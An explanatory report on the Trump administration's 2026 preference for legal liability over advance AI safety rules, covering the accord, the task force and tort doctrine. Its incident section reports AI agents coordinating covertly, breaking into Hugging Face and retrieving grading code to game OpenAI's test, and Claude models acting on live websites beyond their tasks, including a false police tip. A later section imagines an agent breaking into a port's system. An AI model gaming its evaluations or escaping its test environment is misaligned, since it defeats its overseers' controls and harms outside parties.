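# The Trump administration's turn to legal liability as a means of AI safety

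## What happened in autumn 2026, and the legal terms involved

In September and October 2026, US President Donald Trump's administration declined to back new safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Its officials said that companies that build AI systems should instead be liable, under existing laws, for the harm those systems cause. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, or bear a penalty for it, after it has happened. The rules the administration declined to back would bind companies earlier. An advance rule requires a company to test a system, or get approval for it, before anyone is harmed.

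Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", argued that liability would work better than new rules, and Trump said that the Justice Department should intervene if AI models get out of hand. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported for Bloomberg that the policy sets up a dispute over who pays, between the companies that design AI systems and the people who use them. (Insurance Journal republished the article on October 14.) Legal experts told her that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to use. Few precedents establish how careful a company has to be when it develops AI tools. Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told her it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their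 models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct a model to do. Meanwhile, Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are handing more of their operations to AI.

In this report, a developer is the company that trains an AI model and releases or runs it. A deployer is a business that uses a developer's model in its own product or operations, such as an airline with an assistant that rebooks passengers. The user is the person who gives the system its task. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as using websites or running code, to complete a task. An uninstructed act is something an agent does that no human told it to do, which newspapers usually describe by saying the model "went rogue".

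### The incidents

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents broke in mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, and less to steal the answers. On July 19 five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

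OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On September 29, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the report the next day. If that account is right, it matters a good deal in law, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care will consider what its managers had heard beforehand.

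On October 9, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed the second set of incidents, in which its models had taken several unintended actions on real websites. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes two of them. In one, Anthropic had set a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy would not load, the model used the real form on the State Department's live website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

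In the other case, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police had marked the message as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They criticized Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal in its account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

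Similar incidents had been disclosed before. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four earlier cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta has also disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

In these cases, OpenAI and Anthropic each trained the models, ran them and set the tasks, so each was developer, deployer and user at once. The dispute Eastland describes, between the company that builds a system and the business that uses it, therefore did not arise, and cases where it does will be harder. The known damage in the Anthropic cases was also slight. A police department lost some time and a visa office received some useless forms. That is little to sue over, but the same kind of error on another website could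 cause someone a large loss.

### The accord of September 29

Trump's first formal response was a voluntary agreement. On September 29 he and House Speaker Mike Johnson met technology executives at the White House, where Trump and some of the executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from an executive order of the same day. *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), a White House fact sheet, explains that the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The new term therefore doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

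Accounts of the day can leave the impression that the whole industry signed. The copy that Trump posted on his social media site, Truth Social, has a page of signatures, and six people from six companies are on it:

- Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI
- Elon Musk, founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX
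- Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) give the same six names in an Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Microsoft and Amazon had representatives present but did not sign, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. This matters because both companies sell AI services to many businesses, and so work closely with the deployers whose share of any liability is uncertain. Stan also relays reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and then wrote the draft.

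AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) describes the text as under 400 words long, with four substantive points. Each is a "layer" of control that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The second is a separate internal team that checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems found. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three layers.

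None of this is law. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. The signers wrote that it may in time make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" and that how to address the risks was still under discussion. Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

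### The Super Intelligence Force and its warning

Trump had said at the meeting that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4, he announced the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its stated job is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*).

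Four officials lead the task force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, is a vice chair. The others are Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and Scott Kupor, who became head of the federal personnel office the same year. Clayton's background may indicate the task force's direction. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, from May 2017 to December 2020. His official biography at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence credits that period with more than 2,300 enforcement actions and over $10 billion in penalties and surrendered profits. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory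 organization for safety and security standards. American finance has worked this way for decades. An industry body called FINRA writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers, and the SEC supervises it.

Anthropic made its disclosure on Friday, October 9, when the task force was five days old. Late that day, the task force's leaders issued a statement to all AI developers. They wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and then take "swift, decisive action to remedy any and all harm". "Delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would "not be tolerated", they added.

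The leaders sound like regulators, but their statements have little legal content. In the passages that the press quoted, they name no statute, do not define an incident, and do not say how many hours "immediately" allows. Eastland describes the threatened consequences as unspecified. Prompt disclosure would also have done little to shorten the delay that angered the Philadelphia police, because most of that time, from July to late September, passed before Anthropic knew what its model had done. A duty to report at once applies only after somebody has noticed the incident, so a company would have to improve its monitoring to prevent such a delay.

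The task force held its first official meeting on Thursday, October 15, and adopted its charter. Gold (2026), who first reported the meeting in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, wrote that this started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. Counted from October 15, the window closes on February 12, 2027. The members also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". Liability seems to belong under the last of these.

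Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build the system developers will use to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards). According to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

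A day after the meeting, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a voluntary guide to handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents. The document includes the closest thing to an official definition of a model going rogue. Hoefer explains that a "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby undermines the safeguards its operator intended to confine the task or keep humans in charge. If an outsider directed the agent's actions, for example by planting hidden instructions in material that it reads, the agencies do not treat those actions as the primary cause of a control incident. They also define a near-miss, an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable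 or imminent risk of one. Developers who follow the guidance preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, analyze the root cause, and strengthen their controls before they restart the system.

Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, and that seems right. But an event can meet this definition even if it affects nobody outside the company, and most lawsuits need a victim. The government may therefore hear of many incidents for which no one is liable.

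By October 10, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had proposed a bill on developers' liability, and Representative Lori Trahan had released a draft of another (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). By December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI were before Congress, which had enacted none of them.

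| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September | Bessent tells Congress that the creators of AI should be liable for what they build | Stanciuc |
| September 29 | Trump and six company leaders sign the accord; Trump orders the change of name to "super intelligence" | Mascellino |
| October 4 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | CBS News |
| October 9 | Anthropic discloses its models' unintended actions; the task force warns developers | Eastland |
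| October 15 | The task force adopts its charter, which starts the 120 days | Gold |
| October 16 | Three federal agencies publish voluntary practices for incidents | Hoefer |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Los Angeles Times |
| December 4 | Three major proposals to regulate advanced AI are before Congress; none is law | Transformer |

### Kinds of liability

A robot lawnmower can illustrate the legal terms. Suppose a manufacturer builds the mower, and a landscaping firm buys it and runs it on its clients' lawns. One client, a homeowner, sets it to mow on Tuesday. That day, it rolls through a gap in the hedge and injures the neighbor. The manufacturer corresponds to the AI developer, the landscaping firm to the deployer, and the homeowner to the user. Rolling through the hedge is an uninstructed act.

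Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The neighbor has to show that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, and that the shortfall caused her an injury. What counts as reasonable is the hard part. The American judge Learned Hand gave a famous answer in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947): a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L, or

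B < P × L.

Suppose a sensor that detects the edge of the lawn would cost $40 per mower, and without it one mower in 1,000 causes an injury with $100,000 in harm. The expected loss is $100 per mower, so leaving out the $40 sensor is negligent. If the sensor cost $150, leaving it out would be reasonable, and the neighbor would lose the lawsuit.

Courts seldom do this calculation with real figures. They look at what a reasonable manufacturer would have foreseen and what others in the industry do, although industry custom does not settle the matter. Voluntary documents may therefore come to have legal weight. A developer that signed the accord and then let its outside audits lapse would have trouble persuading a jury that such audits are an unreasonable burden. Incident reports could also matter because, as Hoefer notes, they can help courts tell a foreseeable failure from a truly new one.

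Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. The neighbor would recover her $100,000 even if the sensor cost $150 and no sensible manufacturer would have fitted it, but she would still have to prove that the mower caused her injury. American courts apply strict liability only in limited cases, including keeping wild animals, some defective products, and unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. People now argue about whether developing advanced AI belongs on that list.

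Product liability law holds makers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. It overlaps with both of the rules above. If a worker wired this one mower wrongly, it has a manufacturing defect, and the maker is strictly liable however well it runs its factory. If every mower of that model lacks the sensor, the alleged defect is in the design, and courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn, for instance if the manual doesn't mention gaps in hedges. AI models mostly raise questions of design and warning, because every copy of a model is the same and a defect is rarely limited to one copy.

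All of this is civil liability, which ends in a payment or a court order. The person suing usually needs to show only that her account is more likely true than not. Criminal liability can end in a fine or prison. The prosecutor has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, including a guilty state of mind for most serious crimes. If the homeowner steered the mower at the neighbor on purpose, he committed a crime. If the mower went through the hedge by itself, there was probably no crime, though the neighbor may still win her civil case. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also depends on a person's intent, which makes it hard to apply to an AI agent that nobody told to break in.

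An advance rule applies before the mower has hurt anyone. For example, federal safety standards require the blade on an ordinary mower that people push to stop within three seconds after the operator lets go of the handle. A company that sells a mower without this feature breaks the rule even if no customer is hurt. The two approaches can work together because, under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a maker who complies with a federal safety standard can still face an ordinary lawsuit for harm.

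### Who can bring a case

It also matters who is suing, because the administration's policy relies on several different enforcers and they do not have the same powers.

In a private suit, the injured neighbor sues for her own losses. She may sue the manufacturer, the landscaping firm and the homeowner together, and in most states the court can divide the damages among them by their share of the fault. Contracts between the three may then change who pays, for example if the landscaping firm had promised the manufacturer to cover any claims. For AI, private suits would answer Eastland's question of who pays, one case at a time.

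In a state suit, a state's attorney general sues on behalf of the public under state law, often a consumer protection statute. The attorney general can seek penalties and a court order changing how the company operates, without waiting for each victim to come forward. California's case against OpenAI is a state suit.

Federal agencies and the Justice Department can generally act only where Congress has given them a statute to enforce. Under the statute that covers mowers, a manufacturer that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately, and it risks civil penalties if it knowingly fails to do so. The Super Intelligence Force also used the word "immediately" in its demand on October 9. Federal lawyers would have to find a statute that covers what the agent did before they could enforce that demand with a penalty or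 act on Trump's remark about the Justice Department.

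## The administration's case: existing liability law instead of new rules

The administration's case for liability comes largely from officials' replies to an industry proposal. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in which he called on the leading developers to slow down together and agree on safety standards. Two Anthropic researchers had warned the week before that AI could lead to human extinction. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Musk endorsed Amodei's plan. Over the next nine days, Sacks, Trump, Bessent and Ferguson each objected to some part of it.

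### What each official said

Sacks replied the same day. He had left his job as White House AI and crypto czar in March, and by September he was a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Wright (2026), in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*. He therefore advised the president but no longer ran policy. (This is the council that the Super Intelligence Force later chose to write its report on AI risk.)

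In a post on X, Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down on their own but should not demand concessions for doing so. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and that they should stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. He told them the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it", and that insisting on their preferred rules first "will look like blackmail of the public and the political system". He also played down the danger, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

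On Monday, September 14, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as Trump's third rejection of AI safety rules in three days. The day before, Trump had told reporters that he did not want to fall behind China.

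Trump's claim differs from Sacks's. Trump was describing what the government can do to AI companies, and he did not mention lawsuits by people whom AI has harmed. His remark that the Justice Department should step in also concerns federal power. He named no statute, and his one example was Amodei. In the fuller quotation that Reuters supplied for KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, he said the administration had already stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, but he did not explain what he meant. Scribner notes that the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stalled the release of Mythos, one of its models. If Trump had those actions in mind, they are poor evidence for a liability policy, since neither compensated anyone for harm.

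Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the fullest statement of the administration's case on Tuesday, September 15, when he testified before the House Financial Services Committee. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) reports that Representative Juan Vargas, a California Democrat, asked him what the administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent said his department had worked on safety "nonstop" since Anthropic released Mythos, whose hacking abilities had led him to call bank chief executives to a meeting in April. He said the government should not give the AI labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for", and that the surest route to safety was to hold the creators "liable for what they build and generate". When Vargas asked him to say more, he urged both houses of Congress not to give the labs "a blank check on liability".

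He returned to the subject on CNBC on September 21, saying that the break-in at Hugging Face was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He said the government could not absolve the labs of responsibility and take it on itself, and that the labs "can slow down any time they want to".

Bessent's position allowed for government action before anyone sues. At the hearing he also described Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that companies use to coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing fixes. The Treasury oversees it with the federal cybersecurity agency. He objected to exemptions and to what he called "regulatory capture" by the large labs, meaning that the companies a rule is supposed to restrain end up controlling it.

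### The reasoning behind it

Neither Bessent nor Sacks set out the reasoning in full, but most of it is familiar from the economics of law. It starts from the developer knowing more than the regulator. The developer trains the model, sees the test results and decides when to release it, while the regulator has to ask for this information and may not understand it as well. In a 1984 article, "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety", Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that liability has an advantage when the people running a risky activity know more than a regulator about the danger and the cost of reducing it, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.

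A developer that knows about a danger also needs a reason to act on it. A company that keeps the profits from a model while strangers bear the losses will tend to spend too little on safety. If it has to pay for those losses, it will want to reduce them wherever that costs less than paying. This is presumably what Bessent meant by calling liability the best guarantee of safety.

The case against an approval process is partly about competition. The cost of getting a model through an audit depends little on how many customers the company has. If an audit costs $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on the audit, while a startup with $20 million spends a quarter. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, makes this argument and contrasts audits with liability, which grows with what a product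 does. It gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that once licensed American airlines and that in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier. (Erickson discloses that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, which accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.)

Lawmakers can try to spare small companies by applying a rule only above some threshold. Sacks addressed this approach in October, when a safety bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies that are truly at the frontier, but that as written it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.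 As computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies will train models above a limit that only the largest could reach when Congress chose it. Sacks's objection is to one way of setting the threshold, so his opposition to advance rules seems less absolute than his September post made it sound.

But liability also has fixed costs. A startup needs lawyers and insurance too, and a judgment that a large developer could pay out of a week's revenue might put a small one out of business. The argument about competition is therefore weaker if lawsuits are expensive. The argument about speed is stronger. An approval process keeps a model off the market until officials finish reviewing it, whereas a developer facing only liability can release the model whenever it judges the risk acceptable. That speed is a considerable attraction for a president worried about China.

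The remaining step in the argument is that courts can adapt. Legislators have to describe a danger before they can write a rule about it, and AI models change faster than Congress passes laws. A judge can ask whether a company took reasonable care with an AI system even if nothing like it existed when negligence law developed. But other companies will be uncertain about what courts expect until somebody is harmed, sues and wins.

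### An example with numbers

The Hand formula (B < P × L) shows how this would work inside a company, here with invented figures. Suppose a developer tests an AI agent that fills in forms on websites. If the agent gets from the practice sites onto a live one, it could corrupt a hospital's booking system and cause $4 million in losses. Without precautions, the chance of this is 10% a year. The developer can restrict the agent to a list of approved sites, add paid staff to watch its sessions as well, or disconnect it from the internet, which would make the tests less useful.

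| Precaution | Yearly cost | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Approved sites only | $50,000 | 4% | $160,000 | $210,000 |
| Approved sites and monitoring | $150,000 | 1% | $40,000 | $190,000 |
| No internet access | $240,000 | 0% | $0 | $240,000 |

A court applying the formula would weigh each additional precaution separately. The list of approved sites costs $50,000 and prevents $240,000 of expected harm, so leaving it out is negligent. Monitoring costs another $100,000 and prevents another $120,000 of expected harm, so leaving it out is also negligent. Disconnecting the agent would cost a further $90,000 but prevent only another $40,000 of expected harm, so a developer that kept the connection would not be negligent.

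Under a negligence rule, a developer that stops at the approved list spends $50,000 and can expect to pay $160,000 a year in damages on average, for a total of $210,000. If it adds monitoring, it spends $150,000 and owes nothing even when the rare accident happens, because it took reasonable care, so it will add the monitoring. Under strict liability it would pay for every accident, so it would compare the totals in the last column and make the same choice at $190,000. The remaining $40,000 of expected harm falls on the hospital under negligence and on the developer under strict liability.

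No official had to know any of these figures in advance. A regulator who ordered every developer to disconnect its agents would have imposed $90,000 of cost for $40,000 of benefit, and one who required only the approved list would have required too little. The duty also changes without an amendment to any statute. Suppose the next model is better at getting around restrictions, so that the chance of an accident is 4% even with monitoring. The expected harm rises to $160,000, and the developer then has a duty to disconnect the agent at a cost of $90,000.

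In October Anthropic took the step in the last row and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Sacks could fairly cite this as a company correcting itself without an order from a regulator. It is unclear whether fear of lawsuits played a part, because the embarrassment of disclosing that its models had sent false information to the police and the State Department could have been reason enough.

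The example assumes that the developer knows the probabilities, that the victim sues and that the developer can pay. A developer may know the probabilities better than a regulator does and still know them badly. Anthropic, for example, took about two months to notice that a model had sent the false homicide tip. On CNBC, Bessent asked viewers to imagine labs that warn of a 10% chance of an extinction-level event and then ask the government to relieve them of liability. This is an effective complaint about the labs' audacity, but liability cannot make a developer pay for an extinction, the outcome that started the argument in September. Although the Hand formula would justify almost any precaution against so large a loss, afterwards there would be no court to enforce the duty and nobody to collect. Liability might still make a developer more careful in general.

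### The scholarly version

*Untangling AI Liability*, a February 2026 paper by Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Catherine Sharkey of New York University, makes a more careful argument for the courts. It is due to be published in the California Law Review in 2027. Abraham and Sharkey both specialize in tort law, the part of civil law that deals with harm people do to one another outside contracts. They address the objection that an AI model is a "black box", and that if nobody can tell why it did what it did, a court cannot decide whether anyone was at fault.

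Abraham and Sharkey argue that courts mostly do not need to look inside an AI system, because the relevant legal standards do not depend on its "state of mind." In a negligence case, the judge or jury asks what a reasonable company would have done. In a design defect case, they examine the product's design. Abraham and Sharkey add that courts can handle some other AI cases as defamation or invasion of privacy. They conclude that tort principles can resolve many of the apparent difficulties with small modifications or none, and they work through cases involving self-driving cars and chatbots.

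This supports Sacks's position more than Trump's. If civil liability doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, a victim can sue over an uninstructed act without proving that a person intended it. But most serious federal crimes require intent, so the same reasoning gives little help to a prosecutor trying to use the "CRIMINAL" power in Trump's post.

Abraham and Sharkey also partly disagree with the administration. They think it would be a mistake to put all AI under one rule, whether by treating every system as a product, treating every system as a service, or giving the whole industry immunity like that of Section 230, the 1996 federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. They want different rules for different uses and harms, with legislatures creating the rules in some settings. They share Bessent's opposition to a blanket exemption, but they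 do not claim that existing law is enough everywhere. They are also unsure whether tort law can manage such variety, which they call "the critical question".

Abraham and Sharkey recorded the podcast *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do* on November 4 with its host, Tom Lenard of the Technology Policy Institute. Lenard described the goal of safety policy as minimizing the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, which is shown in the last column of the table above. He then asked whether tort law and regulation are substitutes or complements. The administration has treated them as substitutes, but the economics doesn't require that. A regulator could mandate the approved list, which every developer in the example should have, and leave the courts to decide about monitoring.

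Constantin points out that from December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. She presents this as the choice Sacks recommends, but it matches his proposal only partly. European legislators changed the law to settle that software counts as a product, a question on which American courts have disagreed. The EU also combines liability with the AI Act, which contains many rules that apply in advance.

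### Did the labs ask for a liability exemption?

Bessent told the committee that the labs were offering to slow down and adding "please give us a waiver on liability". The public record does not support that. In his essay, Amodei asked for a waiver from antitrust law. He wrote that government officials did not need to take part in the companies' discussions but did need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

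The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the three or four leading developers agree to delay their next models, customers could sue them for restricting supply, and companies that lose such a case pay three times the damages. A waiver would protect the companies when they meet to discuss safety, but not against a claim by the hospital in the example above.

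The companies did not agree that they needed a waiver. According to a Bloomberg report that Wright cites, OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks by mid-September, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not currently think one was necessary.

Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, did address Amodei's request. On September 15, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of leading AI companies' calls for an antitrust waiver. Sacks likewise told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Some critics of the administration agreed. Alvaro Bedoya, a Democratic FTC commissioner whom Trump had fired in 2025, accused the companies of stoking fear to justify "a cartel of billionaire AI companies".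 These are serious objections to the waiver, but they concern competition, not who pays when an AI system causes harm.

Wright takes Bessent to have been talking about Amodei's proposal for an antitrust waiver, which would remove one kind of liability. That could explain what Bessent said at the hearing, but it does not fit what he said on CNBC, where he linked the supposed request to the chance of an extinction-level event, and so to liability for harm.

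An older example would have supported Bessent's claim better. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. But that was one lab backing a bill in one state, months before anyone proposed a joint slowdown, whereas Bessent attributed the request to the labs in general and tied it to the slowdown.

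Sacks complains that an approval process "supersedes" product liability, and approval can work as an exemption from it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that once the Food and Drug Administration has approved certain medical devices, patients generally cannot sue under state law over the safety of the design. An AI developer that won a similar approval regime might escape many lawsuits. But the result depends on how Congress writes the statute, and Congress preserved liability for lawnmowers and other consumer products. There is little sign that Amodei wanted the medical-device version. According to the Patriot Post column, he asked Congress to require transparency and third-party auditing, and his essay contains nothing about product liability. The column treats this silence as suspicious, but it is also what one would expect from someone who had not asked for an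 exemption.

### The administration's record on state law

Negligence and product liability are mostly state law in the United States. State courts developed them and state legislatures amend them. There is no general federal equivalent, so Abraham and Sharkey expect AI cases to proceed "state-by-state". By relying on existing liability law, the administration is therefore relying on the states, after spending much of the previous year trying to stop them from making law about AI.

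In 2025 Sacks and other officials backed a proposal in Congress for a ten-year halt to state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, Trump then told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States that kept such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. He also told Sacks and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to prepare recommendations for a federal law that would override the state ones. A president cannot repeal state law by order, and many states went ahead with their own rules. Levy (2026) reports in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI while Congress had stalled.

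In March 2026, the White House published its legislative framework, which recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and that it not create a new federal body to write AI rules. States would keep the power to enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, against AI companies. The September position is consistent with the framework in that both oppose rules written specifically for AI. The framework did not seek to override ordinary negligence law, which is general law.

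Two other recommendations in the March framework are hard to reconcile with Bessent's principle that creators are liable for what they build and generate. One is that states should not be allowed to penalize developers when a third party uses their models to break the law. If a thief had a model write thousands of convincing emails and emptied a pension fund with the passwords he collected, the developer might be liable for its part under Bessent's principle, but a state could not penalize it under the framework. The word "penalize" may leave room for the pension fund to sue for compensation, though a developer would surely argue that it does not. Either way, the White House recommended a partial exemption for misuse six months before Bessent told Congress not to grant any exemptions, and none of the September remarks quoted here explains how the two positions fit together.

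The recommendation on misuse would matter less for uninstructed acts. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no outside criminal was using them, so the company could not use a third party's conduct as an excuse. But the White House also recommended that states not regulate AI development at all. This could affect such cases, because a plaintiff who says a developer tested its agents carelessly is asking a jury to judge how the company develops AI. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court treated duties enforced through damages suits as a form of state regulation, and a developer could cite that reasoning against a lawsuit like California's. Whether the argument succeeded would depend on how clearly Congress preserved ordinary liability claims. Congress had not enacted the framework by early December, so California's case against OpenAI can proceed without this obstacle.

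## The case for new liability statutes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, agrees with Bessent that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, but he doubts that current law would make them. In October he warned that an AI agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc quotes him.

In a hypothetical case, a freight company uses an AI agent to book unloading slots at a port. No slot is free, so the agent finds a password in an old email, logs in to the port's scheduling system and moves other ships' bookings to make room, corrupting the system. Cranes put containers down in the wrong places, crushing several, and the port closes for six days. The port and its business customers lose $49 million, and families moving overseas lose belongings worth $1 million. Nobody told the agent to break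 in. Its developer had tested, restricted and monitored it as well as any company in the industry does, and a jury would find that the developer took reasonable care.

If a human clerk at the freight company had done this, the clerk would have committed both a crime and a tort. The freight company would probably have to pay as well, since employers are liable for torts that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer supervised them carefully. But an AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort for which an employer or a developer would be liable. The federal hacking law requires intent by a person, and nobody intended this. That leaves negligence, but the developer was not negligent, and the freight company may not have been either. If it was not, the port, its customers and the families would bear the whole $50 million.

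### Where existing law falls short

In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, Arnold (2023) said that existing law would handle many AI cases well. But Arnold expected courts to be slow to deal with the rest, because they can rule only on the cases that people bring to them.

One gap in negligence law is that a company generally owes damages only for the kinds of harm it could reasonably have foreseen. AI models sometimes develop abilities that nobody predicted, and Arnold warned that courts may treat the resulting harm as unforeseeable. Each published incident narrows this gap. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a developer could hardly claim it could not have foreseen that an agent might hack another company, but victims of the first accident of a new kind could still go uncompensated.

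If an AI agent is a product, product liability might give the port a claim without proof of carelessness. Arnold noted that American courts had left open for more than a decade whether software is a product. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI policy, published a model product liability bill with a one-page summary. In the summary, the institute argues that developers exploit this uncertainty to claim that state product laws do not apply to them.

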